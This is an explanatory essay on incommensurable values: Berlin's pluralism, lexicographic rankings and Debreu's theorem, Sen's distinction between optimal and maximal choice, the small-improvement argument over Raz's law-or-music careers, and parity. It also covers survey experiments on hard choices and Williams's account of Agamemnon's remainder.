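# Incommensurable goods: why optimisation needs a single ranking and what human choice retains

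## Goods, rankings and exchange rates

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Philosophers disagree about whether such pairs exist, and the answer affects how people, governments and machines ought to choose. Much of economics and decision theory starts from the assumption that any two options can be ranked as better, worse or equal, so a careful enough chooser can always find the best one. Many philosophers reject this assumption. They think that some goods conflict and have no correct rate of exchange, and that a person can choose well between them and still be right to regard what they gave up as a loss.

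The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. The Pythagoreans found that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, the square root of 2, cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers. Ruth Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that this example no longer counts as one, because the real numbers put both lengths on a single scale. This gives some support to those who doubt that goods lack a common measure, since perhaps nobody has found the right scale yet. Aristotle applied the idea to ethics. He suggested that some goods differ so much that no single unit, including money, truly measures them all, though he also hinted that money might do well enough for practical purposes.

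### Values and the options that carry them

An option, such as a job, a law or a medical treatment, carries several values, such as liberty and friendship, in different amounts. Chang's example is a thrilling job in a city far from one's friends. Taking the job brings more challenge and excitement but less intimacy, and turning it down does the reverse.

Ranking one value above another does not determine which option is better. Human life surely matters more than good food, yet Chang describes an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day but works sixteen and spends some of the remaining hours on fine meals. The doctor has made no mistake about value, because a good life needs some balance among goods. Options must also be compared in a particular respect. Two careers may not be comparable as ways of living well, even though one clearly offers more financial security.

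Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values which do not reduce to one. Beauty would reduce to pleasure, for instance, if a painting's beauty were nothing more than the pleasure it gives to those who look at it. Pluralism does not entail incommensurability, because different kinds of value could still have a common measure. Running and throwing are different athletic achievements, but the decathlon's scoring tables convert both into points. Similarly, a pluralist could hold that beauty and knowledge are distinct values and that a certain amount of one exactly makes up for a certain amount of the other.

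Monists hold that there is one master value, which Jeremy Bentham took to be pleasure and John Stuart Mill happiness. If either was right, a conflict between liberty and security is really a choice between a larger and a smaller amount of the same thing. According to Chang, most philosophers find monism implausible, but the dispute depends on how to tell one value from another, and they have made little progress on that question. Monism also does not remove every difficulty. The philosopher Michael Stocker argued that even pleasure has distinct aspects, since the rush of hearing good news differs from the pleasure of a lazy afternoon on the beach, and that someone who rightly chooses the greater pleasure may therefore have reason to regret missing the lesser.

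### Berlin against the single scale

The best-known modern case against monism is *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the inaugural lecture that the British philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin gave at Oxford in 1958. Berlin attacked the belief that all genuine values must in the end be compatible, which he traced from Plato to the last disciples of Hegel and Marx. Justice conflicts with generosity, public loyalty with private loyalty, and equality with any large measure of individual liberty. He thought these conflicts were permanent, and that even wise and well-meaning people in an ideal world would have to sacrifice some ultimate ends to others.

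He added a second thesis, that human goals are "many, not all of them commensurable". In his view, anyone who supposes that all values can be graded on one scale, so that a chooser need only look to see which is highest, treats moral decision as something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

The claim that values permanently conflict is different from the claim that they lack a common scale, and evidence for the first is weak evidence for the second. A shopper with ten pounds cannot buy two ten-pound books, even though their prices give them a common measure. Chang reads Berlin's "incommensurable" as meaning only that two values cannot both be fully realised. Berlin's remark about the slide rule shows that he also denies a common scale, but he supports this mostly by appealing to what moral choice is like and to the freedom of the people who make it. He also blames faith in a final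 harmony for the slaughter of individuals in the name of great ideals. Even if he was right about the history, those effects would not show that the belief is false.

Berlin thought that people can still judge between options if pluralism is true. He defended compulsory schooling, for example, on the ground that ignorance is worse than the restraint needed to cure it. A monist would reply that if ignorance is worse, it must involve more of something than restraint does, and that this something is the master value. The reply works only if a ranking needs a common unit.

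### What a ranking needs

A ranking is complete if, for every pair of options, one is better or the two are equal. It is partial if it leaves some pairs unranked, meaning that neither option is better and they are not equal. For example, a partial ranking can consistently place x and y above z while leaving x and y unranked against each other. If two options are equal, anything better than one is also better than the other, but this need not hold if they are unranked. The best-known argument for incommensurability relies on this difference.

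A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options and the same number for equally good ones. The numbers may record only the order of the options, like finishing places in a race, or they may form a cardinal scale, like degrees on a thermometer, where the size of the gap between two numbers is also meaningful. An exchange rate is the amount of one good that exactly makes up for the loss of a given amount of another.

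A complete ranking can exist without an exchange rate. For example, a town council might rank its plans by the number of lives they save and consider parkland only to break ties. Economists call such a rule lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

| Plan | Lives saved | Hectares of parkland | Rank under strict priority | Rank if one life = 100 hectares |
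|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 500 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 10,000 | 4 | 1 |

Strict priority puts all four plans in order, and would do so for any others, but under it no amount of parkland makes up for one lost life. The council could try to imitate this rule with a very steep exchange rate, such as 20,000 hectares to a life, which reproduces the order A, B, C, D. But a new plan that saves one life and creates 50,000 hectares would rank first at that rate and below C under strict priority. Any rate, however steep, will depart from strict priority when a plan creates enough parkland.

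So the monist's reply to Berlin fails as it stands. People can put options in order without measuring them in a common unit. (Whether they should use this particular rule is another matter, and Chang's doctor is a reason to doubt it.)

The council can even give each plan a single score by adding h/(h + 1) to the number of lives, where h is the number of hectares of parkland. The added fraction rises with h but never reaches 1, so it can break ties but never outweigh a life. Plan A scores 3, plan B about 2.998, plan C about 2.91 and plan D just under 2. This is a scoring function, a rule that gives each option one number by which to order it, and it sets no fixed exchange rate between lives and hectares.

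The trick works because lives come in whole numbers, so the numbers between 2 and 3 are free to represent all the possible amounts of parkland. It fails if both quantities vary continuously. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function can represent a lexicographic ranking of this kind. Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose that such a function existed. For each amount of the more important good, the option with two units of the lesser good must score higher than the option with one unit, so there is an interval of numbers between the two scores. The whole interval must be higher for a larger amount of the important good, so no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers. This is impossible, because one can list all the fractions, but no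 list contains all the real numbers.

Comparability and transitivity (if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z) are not enough to guarantee a utility function. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (Varma, 1989) points out that the finance theorists Fama and Miller asserted that they are. In *The Foundations of Utility*, Chipman (1960) showed how to represent rankings more generally, by giving each option a string of numbers and comparing the strings in dictionary order. To represent each option with a single number, he added an assumption he called the Axiom of Substitution.

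Debreu's theorem is easy to overrate, though. Dean also proves that a complete ranking has a utility function whenever the options can be listed one by one, and any set of options that a person or a computer actually works through is finite. A partial ranking is a much more serious obstacle, even with only two options. If x and y are each given a number, either one number is larger or the two are the same, so the scores present one option as better or both as equal. Neither is true if x and y are incommensurable.

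### The best and the unbeaten

In *Reason and Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) addresses how to choose when a ranking has gaps by separating two standards that people often conflate in ordinary speech. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but if the only options are x and y and neither is ranked against the other, both are maximal and neither is optimal. Optimising means choosing an optimal option, and maximising, in Sen's sense, means choosing a maximal one.

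Sen's main example is Ashraf, who can stop one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh and kill nobody. The other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Sen holds that Ashraf may reason as well as anyone could and still find neither outcome at least as bad as the other. Both outcomes are still better than the destruction of the whole of Iraq, so if that is also an option, he has every reason to avoid it. He may then sensibly prevent either of the two attacks.

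The same advice would have saved Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starves between two haystacks. Sen supposes that the ass could not work out which haystack was better, and died "for the cause of 'optimal choice'". Each haystack was maximal, because the ass could identify nothing better, and starving was clearly worse than both. In the usual telling the haystacks are equally good, but Sen thinks this makes the ass needlessly stupid, since it could then see that it would lose nothing by taking either.

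The donkey's problem still differs from Ashraf's. One haystack probably was larger, and a closer look would have shown which. Sen calls this kind of gap in a ranking tentative. Ashraf's gap is assertive, because he has concluded that the outcomes cannot be ranked, and more facts would not change that. Someone who believes that all goods have a correct ranking can accept everything Sen says about the donkey and insist that Ashraf, too, simply doesn't know which outcome is worse. The advice to maximise is good on either view, so its success is not evidence for one over the other.

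Sen accepts that reasoning alone cannot determine which of several maximal options to take. But people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. Sen (1997) had earlier called this "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*.

A chooser can optimise without a complete ranking when one option beats everything else on the menu, even if two of the other options are unranked against each other. But a chooser that has to find an optimal option on every menu it might meet needs a complete ranking. Some of those menus contain just two options, and a pair has an optimal member only if one is better or the two are equal. A maximiser can do without a complete ranking because it needs only an option that nothing else on the menu beats. Every finite menu has such an option, provided that "better than" is never circular.

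### Words, and three claims

Authors use the main terms differently. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms, so for him it is a contradiction to say that two things are incommensurable and the first is better. Chang can say this consistently, because she reserves "incommensurable" for values that lack a common cardinal unit, and one such value can still rank above another. Sen also takes commensurability to be about units, and thinks the topic is over-hyped, since a man who loves bananas and hates apples has no trouble choosing between them. James Griffin extended "incommensurable" to cases where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another, as lives outrank parkland for the council.

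From here on, this report follows the usage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. They are incomparable when no positive comparison holds between them. Incomparability is one possible explanation of incommensurability. Another is what Chang calls parity, a proposed fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, in which the options can still be compared. A hard choice is any choice between incommensurable options, and may be as minor as what to eat for breakfast.

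Three claims need separate tests:

1. Incommensurable options exist.
2. Optimising requires a ranking, so a system that always picks the highest score must order even those options that have no correct order.
3. A human chooser keeps something that a scoring function lacks, such as a justified sense that the rejected option still had a claim.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. If every pair of goods had an exact exchange rate, an optimiser would still need a ranking, and there would be a correct one to use. If some options are incommensurable, an optimiser could still use a partial ranking, as long as every set of options included one at least as good as all the rest. If Stocker is right about regret, a person could have reason to regret missing the lesser of two pleasures even if pleasure were the only good and every amount of it could be given a number.

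## A career in law or a career in music

Joseph Raz imagined someone who could have an equally successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, which also seems wrong in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling of the example.

An exchange rate between these careers would be the salary at which the lawyer's life is exactly as good as the clarinettist's. Raz's example gives a reason to doubt that any such salary exists. How strong this reason is depends on why the two careers are so hard to rank, and philosophers have given several incompatible explanations.

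### A raise of a thousand dollars

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument, and uses a raise of $1,000 as the improvement. It has three premises:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with the raise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the raise is not better than the musical career.

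Suppose the two original careers were equally good. Anything better than one would then also be better than the other. Law with the raise is better than law without it, so it would also be better than music, which contradicts premise 3. The careers are therefore not equally good. By premise 1, neither is better, so they are incommensurable.

Supposing that law and music are equally good, the argument needs transitivity to infer that law with a raise is better than music because it is better than law: if x is better than y, and y is exactly as good as z, then x is better than z. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, claim to reach the conclusion by logic alone. They assume that the careers are equal and then replace "law" with "music" in premise 2. But two careers can be equal in value without being the same career, so the substitution is safe only if equally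 good options compare in the same way with everything else, which is the transitivity assumption again.

The same two philosophers had earlier described anyone who accepts all three premises as violating transitivity, a view that Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, attribute to most of the field. This description is easy to misread, because the premises violate only the transitivity of "not better than", while "better than" stays transitive. Law with the raise is not better than music, and music is not better than law, yet law with the raise is better than law. The same pattern holds for fitting one box inside another. A long thin box does not fit inside a squat one, nor the squat one inside the long one. A slightly smaller copy of the long box fits inside the original but still not inside the squat box. Someone who accepts the three premises about careers need not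 be any more confused than someone who says this about boxes, and only has to give up the idea that the ranking is complete.

The argument is older than Raz's example. R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa.

Premise 2 looks the safest of the three, but it has critics. Some object that the extra money makes law a better legal career without making it a better career. Chang replies that the argument can then run inside the law, comparing a job in public-interest law with one in corporate law. A deeper worry is that improving something in one respect does not always improve it overall. Chang thinks that too much pleasure can unbalance a life and make it worse. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend the opposite principle, Strong Pareto: if one thing is better than another in some respect and at least as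 good in every other, it is better overall. They compare a life that scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning with one that scores 100 and 50. If the second life is worse because it is lopsided, they say, then balance is a further respect in which lives can be good or bad, and the second life does worse on it, so it is not at least as good as the first in every other respect.

Another possibility is that a $1,000 raise is too small to count as an improvement. The philosopher Cristian Constantinescu similarly doubts that adding two mildly insightful lines to a David Lodge novel would clearly make it a better book. Hedden and Muñoz answer that if the change is big enough to make the book more insightful, it is hard to see why it is too small to make the book better. The small-improvement argument doesn't require their whole principle, only one pair of careers for which a raise is an improvement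 but still doesn't settle the choice between them.

### Ignorance, and the case for a complete ranking

Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the chooser cannot tell. The legal philosopher Donald Regan pressed this objection against Raz, and Forrester (2022) defends it in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*. The objection explains why the raise makes no difference. Suppose the chooser cannot tell whether law is worth $20,000 a year more than music or $20,000 less. A raise of $1,000 won't help her find out, so she will still say that neither career seems better.

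Chang looks for a case that ignorance cannot explain. Someone tastes a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She is surely the authority on how drinks taste to her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of one drink fades before you taste the next, so Chang also offers the example of two dresses seen side by side. But Chang admits that someone could accept that ignorance doesn't explain the drinks case and still maintain that it explains the career case, because nobody has the same authority over which career is better.

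Chang imagines an appointments committee comparing the published work of two philosophers. The members read everything, argue about it at length, collect opinions from around the world and conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. They think their evidence supports this conclusion, not that they lack the evidence to decide. If one candidate is in fact better and the members just don't know which, then careful people make this kind of mistake all the time, and Chang thinks defenders of that explanation should say why.

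According to the epistemic theory of vagueness, which Timothy Williamson defends, an exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but we can't discover what it is. If "better career" has a hidden boundary of the same kind, a committee could know everything about the candidates and still be unable to find it.

Chang asks us to raise the salary of the legal career one dollar at a time, from a level where law is clearly worse than music to one where it is clearly better. She thinks that one dollar cannot turn a worse career into a better one. It follows that at some salary in between, law is neither better nor worse. If it were exactly equal to music there, fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, yet those two salaries are only a dollar apart. So the careers are not equal either. Someone who accepts the ignorance view has to say that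 a difference of a dollar or less does take law from worse to better, and that we don't know where. This is hard to believe, though no harder than the claim about hairs.

If ignorance is the only reason we can't rank the two careers, there is a precise salary at which law stops being worse than music, and it is sensible to ask for the exchange rate even though we may never find it. But the fact that we *could* be ignorant of a ranking is no reason to think that one exists, so its existence needs a separate argument.

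Messerli and Reuter quote Regan as calling comparability his "working hypothesis" and adding that "nothing is obvious in this area". Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl go further in *The Case for Comparability* (2023). They argue from the way comparative words work that one of any two things must be at least as good as the other, and that the same holds for "taller", "heavier" and every other comparative.

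The connection between "good" and "better" shows why someone might believe this. If one career is good and another is not, the first is presumably better. People also move the standard for a good career up or down, as they do with the standard for a tall person. Suppose they set the standard so that law just passes with the raise and just fails without it. The musical career must either pass or fail. If it passes, it is good and law without the raise is not, so music is better than law, and premise 1 is false. If it fails, law with the raise is good and music is not, so law with the raise is better than music, and premise 3 is false.

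Someone who accepts incommensurability can block this argument by denying that a good career is always better than one that is not good, at least when the two are good in very different ways. This denial is hard to accept, because the inference it rejects looks as safe as concluding that Ann is taller than Bob because she is tall and he isn't. But whether a career is good depends on money, interest, freedom and much else, while whether a person is tall depends only on height, so rules that hold for height may not hold for careers. Even if they do, a complete ranking guarantees only that every legal career is better than, worse than or equal to the career in music. There may be no salary that makes the two exactly equal, so full comparability alone does not supply an exchange rate.

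### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

The philosopher John Broome thinks there may be no definite answer to which career is better, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On his view, "better than" is vague and the two careers are a borderline case, so there is no hidden fact that we are ignorant of. This differs from incommensurability, because if the careers were incommensurable, it would be false that law is better, whereas on Broome's view it is neither true nor false.

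On this view the small-improvement argument fails because premises 1 and 3 are not true. They only seem true because nobody can truly assert the opposite. Nicolas Espinoza similarly objects in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument does not distinguish incomparable options from options whose comparison is indeterminate because the words are vague.

Broome also gives a positive argument in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), based on what he calls the collapsing principle. The principle applies to any comparative, such as "heavier" or "better". If it is false that y is heavier than x, and not false that x is heavier than y, then it is true that x is heavier than y. He reasons that any asymmetry is enough to settle a comparison, just as the slightest tip of a balance shows which of two objects is heavier.

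The collapsing principle can be illustrated by comparing a fixed musical career with legal careers that differ only in salary. Law is worse than music at $40,000 and better at $400,000. Suppose that from $90,000 to $150,000 the two are incommensurable. It is hard to believe that law is not better at $150,000 but becomes better at $150,001, so there are presumably some borderline salaries just above this range. Suppose $155,000 is one of them, so that it is neither true nor false that law at that salary is better than music. It is false that music is better than law at $155,000, because this is already false at $100,000 and raising the lawyer's salary cannot make music better by comparison. The collapsing principle then implies that law at $155,000 is better than music, which contradicts the assumption that this is neither true nor false.

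The same reasoning eliminates every other borderline salary, so any range of incommensurability must have perfectly sharp edges. Broome finds that incredible and concludes that there is no such range. His own view avoids this problem because he thinks the whole middle stretch is vague in both directions. It is not false that law is better, and not false that music is better, so neither career has the kind of advantage that would set off the collapse.

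The argument depends entirely on the collapsing principle, which has counterexamples. A music college might count one applicant as stronger than another if and only if she is at least as good in both technique and expression, and better in at least one of them. Ana's technique is clearly better than Ben's, but whether her playing is at least as expressive as his is a borderline question, neither true nor false. It is false that Ben is stronger, because his technique is worse. It is not false that Ana is stronger, because she would be if her playing were at least as expressive as his. By the collapsing principle, it is therefore true that Ana is stronger. But under the college's rule, that can be true only if it is true that her playing is at least as expressive as Ben's, which is neither true nor false.

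Broome could reply that nobody judges careers by such a strict rule, since we let a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. That may be so, but he proposed the principle for comparatives in general. If it fails for "stronger applicant", he needs a special reason to trust it for "better career". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erik Carlson, Luke Elson and Johan Gustafsson have all published counterexamples, while others have tried to repair the principle. Broome still holds his view, and a recent collection on incommensurability edited by Andersson and Herlitz includes a new defence of it.

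The view that vagueness makes the careers hard to compare can be defended without the principle. Everyone already accepts that some words are vague, so this explanation doesn't require a new kind of relation between values. That seems a better reason to take the view seriously than Broome's own argument, though it only makes vagueness the more economical explanation and doesn't show that incommensurability is impossible.

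Chang objects to the economical version too. People can settle whether a borderline case counts as bald by stipulation, or even by tossing a coin, and nothing is lost. In a passage that Reuter and Messerli quote, she denies that anyone could properly settle in this way whether a career in law is better than one in philosophy. The difference is familiar, but it may only reflect how much more depends on the answer about careers. Whether someone goes to prison can depend on how a judge applies a vague word in a criminal statute, and nobody thinks the judge should toss a coin.

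If the vagueness explanation is right, there is an exchange rate only in a weak sense. Each acceptable way of making "better" precise gives a salary at which law stops being worse than music. No single salary is correct, because different ways give different salaries and there is no reason to favour one over the rest.

### Parity and rough equality

The small-improvement argument shows at most that neither career is better than the other and that they are not equally good. To conclude that they are incomparable, one has to assume that two options can compare only as better, worse or equally good. Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it. She thinks the careers may be on a par, a fourth relation that would make them comparable.

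Chang defends this claim with the chaining argument. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity and imagines a long series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, ending with a hopeless one named Talentlessi. A similar series can start with Raz's successful clarinettist and get slightly worse in one respect at a time, until it reaches someone who can barely play and earns almost nothing. That career is plainly worse than the lawyer's, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a tiny change in one respect cannot make two very different options incomparable if they were comparable before. If she is right, each step back up the series preserves comparability, so the successful clarinettist's career is also comparable with the lawyer's. If the small-improvement argument is sound too, the successful clarinettist's career is comparable with the lawyer's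 but is not better, worse or equal.

Chang accepts that her principle about tiny changes has exceptions. Suppose that two people's welfare levels are 10 and 9 in one situation and 9 and 10 in another, and that there is no way to weigh one person's welfare against the other's. Then the only rule available may be that a situation is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, which makes the two situations incomparable. Raising the first person's level in the second situation from 9 to 10 makes that situation better than the first, so a small change has made incomparable options comparable. Chang thinks that her principle holds only where people can balance the relevant considerations against each other, as when they weigh a salary against pleasant working conditions.

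Another problem is that enough small changes can add up to something new. A lawyer whose pay rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600 becomes rich at some point, and that may matter in a way that no single raise did. Chang replies that some series of small changes avoid this, and that her argument needs only one such series.

The chaining argument also resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. If "comparable" is vague, the principle could seem true at every step and still lead to a false conclusion. Chang suggests that comparability, unlike baldness, is all or nothing, but she does not claim this settles the matter.

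Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, points out that someone who believes in only three relations will reject Chang's premise that a small change cannot make comparable careers incomparable. Going up the series, the clarinettist's career is at first worse than the lawyer's and at some point stops being worse. Chang's opponent will say that the two careers stop being comparable at that point. Chang finds it incredible that such a small change could have such a large effect, but on her own view a change of the same size takes the career from being worse than the lawyer's to being on a par with it. If a small change can do that, it is not clear why it could never make the careers incomparable. The chaining argument will persuade people who already find a fourth relation natural, but it gives others little reason to accept one.

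The fourth relation is also hard to explain. Carlson quotes an earlier attempt by Chang to explain it by analogy with distance. London is 345 air miles from Glasgow, and this difference favours neither city. Similarly, she suggests, two options on a par differ in value without the difference favouring either. Carlson objects that goodness belongs to each option, so one career can have more of it than another, whereas distance belongs only to a pair of cities. If we replace distance with something each city does have, such as how far north it is, the difference favours one of them.

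Carlson thinks that parity can be defined using only "better than". His definition is technical, but the two careers illustrate it. Suppose that salaries rise in whole dollars, and that law pays the highest salary at which it is still not better than music. Law is then better than the original legal career and *almost* better than music, because any further improvement would make it better than music. In Carlson's terms, this puts the original legal career on a par with music. The two careers lie within a band, and a large enough raise would take law out of it. If they were incomparable in the strictest sense, no raise would be enough. The definition makes parity much less mysterious, but it gives the band a precise upper edge, which Broome finds incredible.

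James Griffin and Derek Parfit had earlier proposed that such options are roughly equal. In Parfit's example, a novelist and a poet are competing for a literary prize and neither is worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first, but he is not necessarily better than the novelist. "Roughly equal" means that the comparison itself is imprecise, not that the difference is small or the choice unimportant. Parfit later insisted that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", rather than a result of vague words or missing knowledge.

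It is unclear how Parfit's proposal differs from parity. According to Chang, he still has only three basic relations, each with a precise and a rough form, so he hasn't really rejected the Trichotomy Thesis. But both proposals have the same implications for Raz's example, and no judgement about a raise could distinguish them.

The two views differ slightly on exchange rates. If the careers are on a par, no salary makes them exactly equal, and we can give only a range of salaries within which neither is better. Parfit's view allows an imprecise rate, because he thinks values can be roughly measured. On his view, the clarinettist's life might be worth between $90,000 and $150,000 a year in a lawyer's salary, with no more exact figure. For someone deciding whether to accept a job offer, the two views have nearly the same implications.

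### More than one ranking

Włodek Rabinowicz defines one option as better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it. He calls two options on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. A person who prefers law and a person who prefers music can therefore both be reasonable, even if they agree about every fact.

This handles the small-improvement argument neatly. Consider three permissible rankings, from best to worst:

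| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | Law with the raise | Law | Music |
| Second ranking | Music | Law with the raise | Law |
| Third ranking | Law with the raise | Music | Law |

Each ranking is complete and transitive. All three rankings put law with the raise above law without it, so the raise makes law better. They disagree about whether law is above music, with or without the raise, so neither comparison has a single right answer. All three premises are therefore true without anyone having incoherent preferences.

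The account also allows many more relations than Chang's four. A person might prefer the first of two options, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no comparative attitude. At least one of these four attitudes must be permissible, which gives 15 possible relations, one for each combination of permissible attitudes. Rabinowicz regards these as logical possibilities and accepts that other considerations may rule some out.

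In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022) measure how commensurable two options are by the proportion of permissible rankings that agree about them. If 98 of 100 permissible rankings put law above music, the careers would be very nearly commensurable, whereas a 50–50 split would make them far from commensurable. A $1,000 raise might increase the number of rankings that favour law from 50 to 51, which would explain why the raise seems to count in favour of law without settling the choice.

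Gustafsson argues that if Chang's reasoning shows that there is a fourth relation between values, similar reasoning should show that there is a fourth kind of preference. Rabinowicz would then have to add to the attitudes he uses to explain parity. He must also explain what makes a ranking permissible. If preferring either career is permissible only because neither is better, his account explains permissible preferences in terms of value instead of the other way round. It needs an independent limit on reasonable preference, and any such limit will be controversial.

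In its favour, the account fits how people talk about exchange rates. One musician might give up the clarinet for $100,000 a year and another only for $300,000, and neither is necessarily mistaken. Each permissible ranking can have its own rate, though no rate is correct for everyone. A scoring function can represent any one of the three rankings in the table, but it cannot represent only what they have in common, because that leaves law and music unranked.

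### What people say when asked

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions to these examples, but Messerli and Reuter tested other people's. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked 99 to compare a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as an artist. Another 97 compared two careers at similar law firms. Participants could answer that the first option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. The researchers then added two holidays to one option and asked again.

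Among those who had first answered "neither", 78 of the 92 people comparing law firms switched to the option with the holidays, but only 9 of the 42 comparing law with art did. In a second study, about 77% of people who had seen no difference between two fitness clubs chose the one with a small incentive. When the choice was between going out with friends and doing sports, 60% still answered "neither" after the incentive. These large differences are good evidence that people do not treat the careers as exactly equal.

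Messerli and Reuter go further and say that their data seem to refute Regan. But ignorance would produce the same answers. A person who has no idea which career is better will not find out from two extra holidays, and the questionnaire did not let anyone answer "I don't know". The researchers think it implausible that people would still be unsure of their preferences after the improvement, but we should expect this if they were very unsure to begin with. In the follow-up experiments by Reuter and Messerli, participants had to name two options for which they "could not tell" which was better, which comes close to asking for options whose ranking they did not know.

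Both papers also checked premise 2 and found that people who stayed at "neither" often did not think the supposed improvement was an improvement.

| Choice | Improvement | Stayed at "neither" | Of these, said the improved option beat its original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or art | Two holidays | 33 | 20 (61%) |
| Two drinks | 5% discount | 21 | 6 (29%) |
| Two events | 5% discount | 14 | 3 (21%) |
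| Two courses of study | 5% discount | 29 | 17 (59%) |
| Two countries, for one year | $1 a week | 39 | 13 (33%) |
| Two countries, for 25 years | $1 a week | 42 | 22 (52%) |

Only 20 of the 99 people who compared law with art gave all the answers that the small-improvement argument requires. Many of the others may have ignored the improvement because it was trivial. But when Reuter and Messerli put the discount question to 103 new people without the earlier questions, between 85% and 91% said that the discounted option was better. Having just answered "neither" seems to have made people more likely to answer it again.

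Reuter and Messerli conclude that most people accept all three premises only when a choice is important. The table supports this only weakly. The difference between one year abroad and 25 has a p-value of 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values for the differences between courses and drinks (0.035) and between courses and events (0.022) are below the threshold, but not after correcting for three comparisons.

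In a further study, Messerli and Reuter examined whether people treat careers as strictly incomparable. They asked 71 people who saw no difference between law and architecture how many extra holidays would win them over to one of the two, and the average answer was about nine. If the careers were strictly incomparable, they reasoned, people could only be choosing for the sake of the holidays, so those who cared most about holidays should ask for the fewest. They found almost no correlation (r = −0.07) and took this to favour parity or rough equality. But someone who can weigh holidays against the rest of a career should also need fewer of them if she values each one more. Both views therefore predict a correlation, and its absence does not favour either. Answers were also limited to between 0 and 21 holidays, so participants could not say that no number would be enough.

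The experiments also bear on Chang's remark about coins, because Reuter and Messerli asked whether tossing a coin would be an appropriate way to choose. Of the 64 people who had stayed at "neither" after the discount, 37 said yes, as did 53 of the 82 whom the discount had won over. The stakes mattered more. For one year abroad, 62 of 83 people would accept a coin toss, but for 25 years only 39 of 78 would. These results count against the idea that people reject coins whenever options are incommensurable. They don't refute Chang, who was talking about what people ought to do and thinks they can commit themselves to an option instead. Her argument against vagueness was also about using a coin to settle which career is *better*, while the participants were asked only about using one to choose.

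## Agamemnon's sacrifice and the loss that remains after a justified choice

A career choice like Raz's usually wrongs nobody, so philosophers have looked at harsher cases to find out what remains after a justified choice. The best known comes from Aeschylus's tragedy *Agamemnon* (458 BC). King Agamemnon has gathered a Greek fleet at Aulis to attack Troy, whose prince has carried off his brother's wife, Helen. The goddess Artemis is angry and sends winds that keep the ships in harbour. Calchas, a priest, announces that the winds will change only if the king sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon speaks of the horror of killing her, but also of his duties as commander, and asks how he could become a deserter. He decides to sacrifice her and says "May it be well". He then falls into a violent frenzy, in which he carries out the sacrifice. Years later his wife Clytemnestra murders him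 in revenge.

Even if Agamemnon chose rightly, Iphigenia's claim on him does not seem to have vanished. A remainder is a claim or value that still has force after a justified choice has gone against it. If people can recognise remainders and scoring functions cannot capture them, a human chooser keeps something that a score lacks. But a remainder does not show that the goods are incommensurable. Even if Iphigenia's death is still a loss after the best possible choice, and nothing seems to have made up for it, it does not follow that there is no exchange rate between her life and the expedition.

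### The claim that loses

The British philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Agamemnon in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), a paper that compares conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If a woman believes that a friend was born in 1980 and that he turned 40 in 2018, at least one of her beliefs is false. If his passport gives 1978, she drops the belief about 1980 and has nothing left of it to act on or regret. Conflicting desires need not involve a mistake. A student who stays in to finish an essay may still want to be at the concert she is missing, since only the timetable stops her from doing both.

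Williams thought that obligations resemble desires in this respect. Two obligations usually conflict because of circumstances, so the conflict is no evidence that either is unreal, and choosing to meet one does not show that the other was false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he later argued that a rational person must see conflicts of belief as ultimately eliminable but need not see ethical conflicts that way. In his account, Agamemnon may be convinced that he did the better thing, but he still lies awake, "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty". Williams thought only a glib moralist would call this irrational.

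The comparison with desires explains how a claim could remain after a decision, but not why it would still bind anyone. The student's desire would end if she lost interest in the concert, but Agamemnon's daughter would still have a claim on him even if he stopped caring about her.

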